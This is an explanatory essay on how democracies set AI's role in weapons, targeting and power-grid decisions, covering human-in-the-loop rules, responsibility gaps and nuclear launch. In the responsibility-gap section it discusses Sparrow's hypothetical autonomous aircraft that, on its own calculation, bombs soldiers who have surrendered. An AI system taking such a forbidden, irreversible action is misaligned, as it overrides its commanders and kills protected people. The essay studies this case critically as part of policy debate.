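# Democratic setting of the role of AI in security and infrastructure decisions

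## What it means to fix AI's role in advance

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and the operators of power, water and transport networks now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help with decisions that can lead to deaths. Fixing AI's role in advance means settling, before a system goes into service, which of those decisions it may inform, recommend, carry out or make, and under whose authority. The democratic version requires elected bodies or citizens to settle these questions, not only the officers, engineers and companies who work most closely with the system.

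The idea predates current AI systems. In an interview with Conn (2017) in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene said that people do not mind machines making decisions, but "we want to have decided that they are the ones making those decisions". Greene's example was a walking robot whose controller does not choose where each foot lands, but has agreed that the robot may choose. This is delegation, which means handing a decision to another person, body or machine while keeping the power to take it back. Greene expected trouble with open-ended tasks, where it is hard to delegate anything without delegating everything. An employee told to "go and solve this" knows not to break the law or spend all the company's money, but someone has to give a machine those limits.

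An air-defence crew that sees an unidentified object closing on its position may have only seconds to decide whether to fire. Holding fire could let a missile kill the people the crew protects, but firing could kill the passengers of an airliner. A grid operator short of electricity on a freezing evening must cut off some districts to keep the whole network from failing, and some of those districts contain hospitals or people who depend on medical equipment at home. The crew mainly has to identify the object in time, while the operator mainly has to choose who loses power, because somebody will lose it whatever the operator does.

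### A scale of delegation

An AI system can stand in four different relations to a decision like these.

| The system | People | Air-defence crew | Grid operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Interpret the information and decide | A screen shows the object's speed, height and likely type | Software forecasts the size of the shortage |
| Recommends | Approve, change or reject; nothing happens until they do | The system advises firing and waits for an officer | Software proposes a list of districts and waits for the operator |
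| Acts under supervision | Watch, and can stop it | The system fires unless an officer stops it | Cuts begin after a countdown unless the operator halts them |
| Acts alone | Set the conditions beforehand and see the results afterwards | The system fires at whatever meets preset criteria | Software disconnects districts and logs what it did |

A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot act until a person approves the action. This covers systems that inform and systems that recommend, including those that carry out the action themselves after approval. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A *reserved decision* is one that a rule requires a human to make.

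The position on the scale is set for each decision, so one machine can hold several positions. An air-defence system might act under supervision against incoming rockets but only provide information about anything that could be an aircraft carrying people. Policy can also give a machine a much smaller role than it is capable of. The US defence company Anduril markets its Altius drone, which can recognise and track targets and fly an entire mission autonomously, as having an operator on the loop. Yet according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the operator reportedly still makes the final decision on each target. The drone therefore only recommends targets, although a change of procedure would be enough to let it act under supervision.

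No single balance between human control and machine autonomy is right for every decision. Dakota Digital Review's *Promise and Peril*, a primer for legislators and citizens, calls this trade-off "the centaur's dilemma", after the Pentagon's image of a part-human, part-machine team. More human control takes away some of the speed that made the machine attractive, while more autonomy raises the risk of unintended errors. Software that defends a network against intrusion works only if it can react instantly and by itself. Almost no one would let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons, even though time would be short there too.

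An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US definition, given in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Such weapons are not new. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, pointed out in an April 2026 paper that the Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx air-defence systems can all engage targets under defined conditions without a person firing each shot. The group argued that modern systems differ in their software. The older systems follow fixed if-then rules that engineers can trace after an accident, whereas modern systems learn their rules from data and can fail unpredictably in conditions that the data did not cover.

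What counts as an autonomous weapon is still in dispute, mainly because it is unclear what it means for a person to have "selected" a target. In US policy, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a specific group of targets that an operator has chosen, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a case in which the formation scatters before the drones arrive, and the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby. It is unclear whether the operator or the drones selected those tanks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The experts have agreed to this description only provisionally. In a working paper of August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states not to weaken or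 narrow it, since every later provision depends on it.

*Critical infrastructure* means systems such as power, water, transport and communications whose failure would endanger the public. The scale applies to these systems as it does to weapons, though the "loop" terms are less common.

### What AI does today

The best-documented system in military targeting is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon and which uses AI to inform and recommend. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. AI models scan live video from satellites and drones and draw a yellow box around possible targets, and human analysts check the labels. When a user picks a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it, taking account of time, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike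 from the same screen. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can search thousands of detections for patterns and help develop courses of action.

The change is in the volume of strikes. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help, ten times what was possible before, by CSIS's account. That averages more than one every 90 seconds, but many people work in parallel, so the average does not show how long anyone had to check a given target. By 9 April the total had passed 13,000, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, which cites US Central Command. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched one from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that drew on more than 2,000.

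Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands the US forces in the region, said in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). It is less clear whether any rule requires this. Defense One (2026) reported that Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets, but Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, called the human-in-the-loop requirement a myth that officials and think tanks keep citing (*Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). If Horowitz is right, Cooper was describing a practice that commanders could change.

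There is less evidence about AI's results than about its speed. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in deaths would not by itself prove that the software was at fault, because the number and kind of strikes also affect the death toll.

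Utilities mostly use AI further from the final decision. According to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*, they use it to forecast weather and demand, predict outages, and find trees that threaten power lines. Forecasts can still matter a good deal. Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, says that a one-degree error in the temperature forecast can shift its demand by about 100 megawatts, and that emergency power can cost up to $100,000 an hour. It also plans to let AI agents "execute multi-step processes autonomously" but declined to say which processes, so outsiders cannot place those agents on the scale. Utilities may struggle to do so themselves. According to one expert in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026), most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why.

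### What, who and when

Arguments about AI in these settings often fail to separate what AI may decide from who settles that and when. The rule "A human must approve every strike" specifies only what AI may decide. A parliament could write it into law, a defence minister could put it in a directive, a company could make it a condition of sale, or a commander could order it for a single night.

People can agree on the limits for AI but disagree about who should set them. In February 2026 Anthropic, whose Claude model supplied Maven's language capabilities, fell out with the Pentagon over contract terms that barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, supported those limits but said lawmakers should put them into law, because basic rights "must not be at the mercy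 of a company's internal policy".

The possible rule-setters are numerous, and most of them were busy in 2026:

- Legislatures can pass statutes. A US Senate committee backed one set of provisions, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July.
- Executives can issue orders and directives. President Trump told the military and the national security agencies in June to adopt AI faster, according to Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. The White House also gave the Pentagon 90 days to review its directive on autonomous weapons.
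- Regulators can impose duties on an industry. New York's Public Service Commission now makes utilities report on their AI use twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).
- Operators, whether a missile battery or a power company, write their own procedures.
- AI companies set terms of use, as Anthropic did.
- States can bind one another by treaty, which is one possible outcome of the United Nations talks.
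- Citizens can decide by referendum, or advise through an assembly whose members are chosen by lot.

Several of these usually apply at once. An air-defence crew, for example, may work under a treaty, a statute, a directive and a supplier's contract.

Rule-setters commonly fix AI's role before deployment, decide it case by case, or let it change as operators adopt new tools. The 2012 Department of Defense directive, since reissued, combined the first two approaches. It allowed in advance the use of supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the weapons did not select humans as targets. Weapons intended for uses outside the listed categories needed approval from senior officials. The present standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" also leaves much to be decided case by case.

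A rule can be set in advance without being set democratically. Emerald AI sells software that asks data centres to reduce their consumption when the grid is under strain. Utility Dive describes terms that both parties agree beforehand, in which the utility defines the size, notice, frequency and duration of the cuts and the data centre sets minimum levels for its supply. This contract between a supplier and its customer fixes the software's role quite precisely, and no voter or legislator has to see it.

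Drift is harder to observe because it doesn't happen on a particular date. A grid operator might buy a forecasting tool, receive an update that also lists districts to disconnect, find the lists sensible, and later switch on a setting that carries them out after a countdown. The tool has then moved from informing to acting under supervision, without anyone treating any of these steps as a decision about who should choose the districts. New York's regulators began their inquiry with roughly this worry. They noted that utilities increasingly use AI for basic tasks while its "actual extent and scope" in their operations remains unclear, and they ordered a complete inventory. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes a similar process in armed forces, where AI tools come to seem normal as they spread through both office and operational systems.

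If nobody sets the roles in advance, the districts still get picked, and whether a person or an AI picks them depends on default settings, the supplier's product plans and how tired the night shift is. Failing to choose can also leave decisions with people by default. A military that never approves an automatic defence leaves the decision to its crews, who react more slowly and make mistakes. *Promise and Peril* urges legislators to make "purposeful rather than default choices", which is compatible with giving AI a large role or a small one.

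### What makes the choice democratic

Voters cannot approve each missile launch or power cut, but they or their representatives can approve how people and AI divide the work of making these decisions. Three conditions make that approval democratic.

Citizens themselves, an elected body, or officials whose mandate traces back to either must authorise the rule. Its makers must give their reasons in public, and the public must be able to change the rule later through the same channels.

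In practice, a decision can have democratic authorisation but weak public reasons. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and its planned Autonomous Warfare Command both have the backing of an elected president. Anyone can read the directive, but the deadlines for setting up the command came in an internal memo that reached the public through Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, so the public reasons are weaker in that case. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since an enemy who knew exactly which objects an air-defence system ignores would imitate them. A government can still publish the principle, the responsible office and the grounds for the rule while keeping the technical thresholds secret. Public reasons also need a shared vocabulary, and Just Security warns that democratic oversight will not work while legislators,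 companies and commentators mean different things by "autonomous".

The power to revise is the condition that weakens most over time. A legislature may keep all its formal powers to change AI's role but find them harder to use each year. After the break with Anthropic, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, explained that the department had relied on a single AI supplier and could not simply switch to other models, because fitting a model into classified systems takes so much work. Maven is also becoming harder to drop. On 9 March 2026 the deputy defence secretary told Pentagon officials that it would become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the general point to Congress that programmes gain defenders once they are funded, forces come to depend on the systems they have fielded, and doctrine adapts to the equipment.

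## The case for reserving some decisions to humans by law

Some writers hold that certain decisions must stay with people however good machines become at making them, and that the law should name those decisions in advance. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, call them the "Non-Delegable Core". A governing decision belongs to the core if it settles someone's fundamental rights, uses coercive power, has irreversible consequences, or needs moral judgment that nobody can fully specify beforehand. A person must be directly involved in making such decisions, and supervising from a distance or reviewing the results afterwards is not enough. An AI system may inform or recommend but may not act, even under supervision.

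The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made a similar demand in the 1970s, arguing that computers lack compassion and wisdom. That argument weakens if machines begin to give wise answers. In *The Non-Delegable Core*, Engin and Hand (2025) appeal to democratic legitimacy instead. They expect the need for reserved decisions to grow as AI improves, because better systems are harder to second-guess and create stronger pressure to defer to them.

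The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* proposes a US version, in which Congress would define "life-altering" decisions in administrative law. An identifiable person would have to review each one and record the reasons for approving or rejecting the AI's proposal. This is a looser requirement, since a reviewer who approves a machine's proposal may have done little of the deciding. Both proposals draw their examples mainly from courts, policing and welfare. A missile strike is more plainly coercive and irreversible than most welfare rulings, but Engin and colleagues leave the boundary in each field to later work.

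Supporters of reserving decisions to humans also argue that people choose better before a crisis than during one, that a technology gets harder to control once it has spread, and that governments should depend on people who can refuse an order, though these arguments do not all support the same law.

### Who answers for a decision

In parliamentary government, a civil servant answers to a minister, the minister to parliament, and parliament to the voters, and people at each level can lose their jobs. Engin and colleagues argue that when a machine makes a decision, this chain of accountability ends in something that cannot bear responsibility, and that having a second AI check the first only makes the chain longer.

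The main example cited for reserving decisions to humans is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Officials gradually removed human review, hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. Robodebt is good evidence that automation can make accountability slow and expensive, but weaker evidence that it makes accountability impossible, because the commission did eventually trace the decisions to people.

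Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that if a machine learns from experience, its makers and operators may be unable to predict what it will do, and then it is unfair to blame them for its actions. Society must either stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they cause.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war by imagining an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the aircraft could choose wrongly, and they do not control what it learns after it leaves them. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the target, and the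 more autonomous the machine is, the less fair it is to punish the commander. Punishing the machine would mean something only if it could suffer. Sparrow compared the aircraft to a child soldier, who is too independent for a commander to control fully but understands too little to deserve blame. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.

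Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, used the child-soldier comparison to argue for the opposite conclusion. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries. Joseph Kony, who led the group, and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Someone who hands car keys to a learner and walks away is negligent, even if the learner has some skill. By the same reasoning, the officers and politicians who send out a nearly autonomous weapon are responsible for its unjust killings.

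Simpson and Müller accept that a smaller gap remains. Engineers build a bridge to a *tolerance level*, a standard of reliability that balances the cost of building against the danger of collapse. If a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years destroys a properly built bridge, people may die without anyone being at fault. Autonomous weapons would sometimes fail in a comparable way. For Simpson and Müller, the moral question is then whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, and governments should regulate its design and manufacture. Their argument also supports regulation by law, but the law would set standards of reliability rather than require a person in each decision.

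Other philosophers propose ways to assign responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest a "blank check", in which a sufficiently senior person accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, would use the military chain of command, which already has to determine who is responsible for what.

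These solutions work less well in a criminal court. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, military commanders can be liable for crimes by their forces if they knew or should have known of them. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a commander may authorise a system long before it attacks, and that a system working at machine speed may give no warning before it does harm. A general who had given open-ended approval could lose their career over the attack, but a court would still ask what the general knew at the time. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make the state responsible instead. Victims could then bring a claim against the state, though no individual would be guilty.

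So the responsibility gap is probably narrower than Sparrow thought in morals and politics, where people can accept responsibility in advance, and harder to close in criminal law. *Autonomous Killer Drones* sets out a simpler principle, that only those capable of responsibility should make morally significant choices. This principle doesn't depend on whether there is a gap, so it would rule out the aircraft even if a general had agreed to take the blame. But it is nearly the same as the claim that a human must make these choices, so anyone who doubts that claim will doubt the principle too.

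### When people have set the terms beforehand

Engin and colleagues argue that a machine's core decisions do not belong to the people who wrote its rules, though it may seem natural to think they do. They say that core decisions are exactly the ones for which rules written beforehand are inadequate. When software applies a principle to circumstances that the people who wrote it never considered, the resulting decision is not theirs.

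The grid operator's decision on a freezing evening tests the criteria for the core. Suppose a public commission holds hearings, exempts districts with hospitals, publishes the order in which the other districts will lose power, and lets software make the cuts in that order when the network is close to failing. A cut could do irreversible harm to someone who depends on a ventilator at home, so the decision meets one of the criteria, and a person should be present whenever it is made. But the commissioners who chose the order can already answer for it, since they can defend it in public and a government can dismiss them. An official who pressed a button that evening would have nothing left to decide and would delay the cuts.

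Engin and colleagues list four criteria, and a decision needs to meet only one to be reserved for humans. Their reply about inadequate rules fits the last criterion, moral judgment that nobody can specify beforehand, but it doesn't show that rules are inadequate for every coercive or irreversible decision. Sometimes people can say quite exactly in advance what should happen, and they may do so more fairly at a hearing than in a control room at night.

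The reply works if the example changes a little. Software might calculate a new order each time from live data about who would suffer most. Nobody would have chosen the districts, and the commissioners could defend only their choice of software. Or families might have taken shelter in a school in the first district on the published list. The software would still cut off that district first, though the people who wrote the list would have rejected that result. A law that took account of these cases would require humans to write the list and decide on any departure from it, but would let software carry out the ordinary cuts. It would also let a legislature authorise automatic fire against incoming rockets, which a strict reading of the core seems to forbid.

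Legislatures already delegate serious decisions without giving up legitimacy. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) notes that US agencies may be more expert than Congress and the courts, and that the law sharply limits their power so that they still act democratically. Legislatures could set similar limits for AI, and tighten or relax them with experience, instead of permanently reserving a core of decisions to humans. But agencies consist of people whom a court or a president can remove. Engin and colleagues concede that an AI system that gives clear reasons and allows appeals may be easier to inspect than an agency, but reply that these qualities improve what the system does without settling who is accountable for it.

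Much depends on how we value accountability. Someone who values it mainly because it prevents bad decisions will give it up for a system that makes fewer of them. Engin and colleagues consider accountability part of what makes coercion legitimate, so in their view fewer mistakes cannot replace it.

### Deciding before the crisis

A crew that has just lost colleagues to a missile will want its defences to fire sooner. A minister whose voters are freezing will want the software expected to restore power fastest, regardless of the rules on testing. Each may be right, but neither is well placed to set a lasting rule. *Precommitment* means binding oneself now to avoid choosing badly later, under pressure.

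The standard example of binding oneself in advance is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), by the political theorist Jon Elster, quotes a passage in which Spinoza applied the story to politics. Spinoza wrote that fundamental laws are a king's permanent decrees, so ministers obey the king when they refuse a command that breaks those laws. A law that reserves a decision to humans binds a government in the same way, and officers who insist on it in an emergency act as Ulysses' crew did.

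Elster had earlier come close to treating constitutions as a way for societies to bind themselves. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to the same book, Elster (2000) credits his change of mind to a remark by the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip that people in politics "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". He calls this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view, and observes that Ulysses, besides binding himself, put wax in the rowers' ears.

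The remark fits reserved decisions rather well. Members of Congress who want to limit AI in the armed forces mostly propose to bind presidents and generals, and in 2026 most of those members belonged to the party out of power. That need not count against their bills. A legislature has every right to bind the executive, and it can do so because it distrusts the executive's incentives, even if it doesn't doubt its own self-control. But talk of society binding itself can hide a contest over power between particular people.

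Binding later generations is harder to defend, because they had no say. Holmes replied in *Precommitment and the paradox of democracy* that some inherited limits make self-government possible, since they protect the procedures by which citizens deliberate. One such limit might be a rule that keeps an elected government from using force without the cooperation of other people. A rule about who can switch off a substation should be easier to change, because it probably doesn't protect those procedures.

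A second doubt is whether such rules bind anyone, since a legislature can repeal its own laws. An individual can hand control to something outside himself, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast, but little outside a society could make it keep its commitments. A rule that is very hard to change may stay in force after it becomes dangerous, while one that is easy to set aside may fail just when lawmakers need it.

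*Ulysses Rebound*, a thesis on constitutional precommitment, answers that this expects too much of a commitment. It uses an example from Elster's own earlier work, in which a smoker tells friends about a plan to quit. The smoker can still smoke, but will face sarcastic comments. A law that reserves a decision to humans similarly makes it harder to hand that decision to AI. A president who wanted to do so would have to ask Congress to repeal the law, or break it and hope that officers went along. Without the law, changing an internal directive might be enough.

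Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, a magazine essay that shares its title with Elster's book, asks how the shipmates are supposed to know which Ulysses to believe, the calm one or the one begging to be untied. The calm Ulysses was right about the Sirens, but a calm legislature may be wrong about a future war, and a commander who begs for an exception may have learned something the legislature did not know. Precommitment is most convincing when the danger is familiar and the likely mistake is predictable. With AI, legislators often have to act before either is true.

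### Acting before the effects are known

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this difficulty in 1980. Early in a technology's development, society could control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. By then, companies, users and other systems depend on the technology.

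Supporters of reserving some decisions to humans conclude that it should be done now. Engin and colleagues add the democratic argument that a later generation that cannot practically remove an AI system from public infrastructure lives under an arrangement it never authorised. Simpson and Müller defend autonomous weapons in principle, but they also see an advantage in settling the question early, since people find it easier to forgo a gain than to give up something they already have. They cite the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines as evidence that states can agree to renounce a weapon. But armies had used landmines for decades by then, so the treaty also shows that states can sometimes give up a weapon already in use.

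An early rule may be a bad one because, as Collingridge argued, lawmakers do not yet know what they are regulating. For instance, they might ban automated power cuts because one generation of software failed. The ban would gain defenders, and it might keep out later software that would have saved lives.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviewed roughly forty years of experience with environmental and safety rules and found the dilemma real but often manageable. Some new technologies carry familiar risks, as when a new engine emits a known pollutant. Civil aviation, nuclear power and large electrical grids pose less predictable dangers, but a limited number of competent organisations run them, and engineers can build several layers of protection. Control has been hardest for diffuse, loosely defined capabilities and for risks that depend heavily on how people and governments respond.

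AI in general is one of the hard cases, but a missile battery or a grid control room seems more manageable because it has a known operator, a limited set of actions and a history of accidents to learn from. This favours rules for particular decisions over rules for kinds of software. A legislature can require that a person order a launch without understanding how a model works. It still has to guess the requirement's disadvantages, which could grow sharply if machines become much faster or more accurate than the people overseeing them.

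Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can correct, keeping several technical options open, and choosing systems that tolerate mistakes. Legislators have two common ways to make a law correctable. A *review clause* requires them to look at it again by a certain date, and a *sunset clause* makes it expire unless they renew it. If the legislature is deadlocked, a law with a review clause stays in force, but one with a sunset clause expires. A sunset clause on a rule that reserves a decision to humans could therefore remove the protection through inaction, possibly in the middle of a crisis. Sunset clauses seem better suited to permissions. For example, a legislature could allow software, for three years, to decide when to cut off districts, after which the decision would return to the operator unless legislators were persuaded to renew the permission.

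That arrangement works only if operators can still do the job. A utility that lets its control-room staff go, or never trains new ones, has a legal option it can't use. To keep the option usable, it has to pay people to practise work that software normally does.

The lock-in argument also does not fully support what Engin and colleagues propose. Their core set of reserved decisions applies "regardless of technical capability", so evidence about performance could not reopen it. Collingridge's reasoning supports going slowly and staying able to change course in either direction. A supporter who relies on both has to say which decisions are reserved permanently and which are reserved only until there is better evidence.

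### People who can refuse

A government that wants to fire on demonstrators, or cut off power to a rebellious city, has always needed many people to do it, and some of them may refuse, stall or tell a journalist. In August 1991 officers of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. A government does not have to persuade machines that a war is just, and they will not desert if it is unjust. If a small group could use force through machines alone, it would not need the consent of the soldiers and engineers who now carry out such orders.

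This argument holds even if a weapon is perfectly accurate and its commander is fully accountable, because the weapon would still remove the check that soldiers provide when they can refuse orders. Greater reliability would make the problem worse. The argument also applies beyond weapons, because engineers at a power company can refuse to disconnect a city much as soldiers can refuse to shell it.

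But people are not a dependable check. Soldiers have carried out many atrocities under orders, and in an authoritarian state they can be killed for refusing. Human control is a weaker check there than in a democracy that protects people who disobey illegal orders. Refusal can also do harm, as when officers ignore a lawful order from an elected government. And designers could build machines to reject some orders. A weapon that would not fire on a hospital, whatever its operator ordered, might be more reliable than a frightened conscript.

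But somebody has to control the settings of such a weapon, and whoever does could remove the restraint from every unit with one update. A government that wants to use an army against its own citizens, by contrast, has to persuade or frighten many people separately. A legislature could try to protect the software by requiring outside inspection or the approval of several institutions for any change, but those safeguards again depend on having people who might refuse to go along.

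Requiring a human to approve each action does little to preserve people's ability to refuse. The Maven targeting cell of about 20 people that did the work of 2,000 could meet this requirement by having a person approve every strike, even though about 99 percent of the people who might have objected are no longer there. To preserve refusal, the law would need to specify how many people must take part, how independent they are of one another, and what protection they have if they say no. Proposals for reserved decisions rarely address these details.

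### Nuclear launch

The decision to use nuclear weapons has the strongest case for being reserved to humans. Its consequences are irreversible on the largest scale, and a mistake could leave no one alive to investigate it. Agreement on the principle is wide enough that the US and Chinese presidents affirmed it together in 2024, but its exact scope is harder to define.

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he told them it was a false alarm. He later explained that a first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, that the satellite system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also said he had been about 50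 per cent sure at the time. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered the warnings.

Petrov's job was to assess a warning. He had no authority to launch anything, and nobody had ordered him to start a nuclear war, although people often cite him as the man who refused to. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might still have waited for radar confirmation. The incident is better evidence for independent judgment than for the refusal of orders, and it is only one case. Software could have applied his rule of thumb about five missiles if someone had thought to include it, and a better system might have recognised the sunlight. But Petrov could draw on an idea of how wars begin that the warning system did not contain, so his superiors got a second opinion that did not share the satellites' error.

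The US has moved in stages towards reserving nuclear decisions to humans. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed it to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, three Democrats and a Republican, tried to put a similar limit into law. Their bill, which Congress did not pass, would have denied federal money for using an autonomous weapon to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select targets for a launch, without "meaningful human control".

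The defence act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024, contains a weaker provision. It is a statement of US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The statement sets out what Congress expects of the Pentagon, but it creates no offence and does not cut off any money.

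On 2 June 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill to ban the use of AI for targeting nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association reported that the text the Senate Armed Services Committee approved eight days later would prohibit AI in the decision to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, but does not include Gillibrand's ban. The difference matters because the order to launch comes after a series of other decisions.

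Suppose the law allows AI to do everything except give the order to respond to an attack. Its analysis of satellite and radar data indicates, with 97 percent confidence, that an attack is under way, and it generates three possible responses with casualty estimates for each. The president has perhaps ten minutes to decide, and every adviser in the room sees the same assessment. Because a human still gives the order, voters and courts know who is responsible for it, and the officers who must carry it out can still refuse, though they would have to base that choice on the same information. Sparrow raised a similar problem about fighter pilots whose displays show objects already labelled by an AI as friend or foe. If a label is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot can be held responsible for firing. The president would likewise be legally responsible for a judgment made mostly by the AI. Automation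 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even against other evidence, would make this problem worse.

A law that reserved only the launch order to humans would still have allowed a machine to replace Petrov, whose job was entirely in early warning.

Gillibrand's approach protects more of the decision, since whoever draws up the targets largely determines what the president can choose, but it would not cover the warning. Extending the ban to everything before the order would go too far. Computers have processed early-warning data for decades, and Petrov was reading their output. AI might also catch a false alarm that a tired officer would miss. A more practical rule would let AI analyse the data but require a trained officer to assess the attack from at least one source that had not passed through the same system, and to report any disagreement directly to the president. Human planners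 would have to prepare some of the options, including the option to wait.

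## The case for general standards applied case by case

A detailed rule suits nuclear warning because the steps are well known and change slowly. Other uses of force vary more. A ship's gun has seconds to stop an incoming missile, usually with only sea and sky around its target. A drone looking for tanks near a village may have an hour, but it may also come across a school bus. If a person had to approve every shot, the gun would fire too late. The drone could still hit the bus if the person saw only a blurred picture. Some officials and scholars conclude that the law should require sound human judgment and leave its form to commanders and operators, who know the weapon, the place and the time available.

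The United States has taken this approach to autonomous weapons since 2012. Its supporters argue that the most important human decision comes at different points for different weapons. It may come when engineers design the weapon, when a commander sets the area and length of a mission, when someone picks a target, or when the weapon fires. A legislature that chose one of these points for every weapon would often choose the wrong one.

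Rules also go out of date. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told NOTUS he expects lawmakers to write a policy on military AI and find that "six months later it's outdated" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

### What rules and standards cost

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed this choice in economic terms. He defines a *rule* as a law whose content lawmakers settle before people act, such as a speed limit. A *standard*, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, gets its content afterwards, when a judge or official decides whether someone's conduct was acceptable.

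Rules usually take more work to write than standards, because lawmakers have to study situations in advance, including some that may never arise. But standards are usually harder to apply, because each driver and judge has to decide what reasonable care means on a particular road. A rule is therefore more worthwhile when people will use it often. It may also change behaviour more, since people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out what it requires.

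Suppose a rule takes 1,000 units of effort to write and 1 unit to apply each time, while a standard takes 100 to write and 10 to apply. After *n* uses, the rule has taken 1,000 + *n* units and the standard 100 + 10*n*. The totals are equal at 100 uses, after which the rule takes less effort overall.

| Uses | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,020 | 300 |
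| 100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 500 | 1,500 | 5,100 |

The table leaves out mistakes. Suppose the rule gives a bad result in 2 percent of uses, because nobody foresaw those cases, and each bad result costs 300 units. That adds an average of 6 units to every use, which cuts the rule's advantage from 9 units to 3. The rule then needs 300 uses to recover the extra 900 units spent on writing it. If 3 percent of uses give a bad result, the advantage disappears and the rule never recovers those units. In air defence, a single bad result might be the loss of an airliner, so even a very small share of bad results could outweigh everything the rule saves.

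People who apply a standard make mistakes too. If crews' misjudgments lose 4 units per use and the rule's poor fit to some cases loses 9, the rule still saves 4 units per use overall and breaks even after 225 uses. So the case for standards depends partly on whether people on the spot make fewer or less serious mistakes than a rule written beforehand would cause, and a tired crew under fire may not.

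Rounds's worry also fits the example. If new software forces lawmakers to rewrite the rule, each version takes another 1,000 units. Even with no misfits, each version saves only 9 units per use, so people would have to use it more than 111 times before the next rewrite to recover those 1,000 units.

A rule can be as subtle as a standard. Kaplow's later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), treats how detailed a law is and when officials supply the detail as separate questions. A rule can have fifty exceptions, so lawmakers who find that a rule fits some cases badly can add detail instead of replacing it with a standard, though the extra detail takes more work to write.

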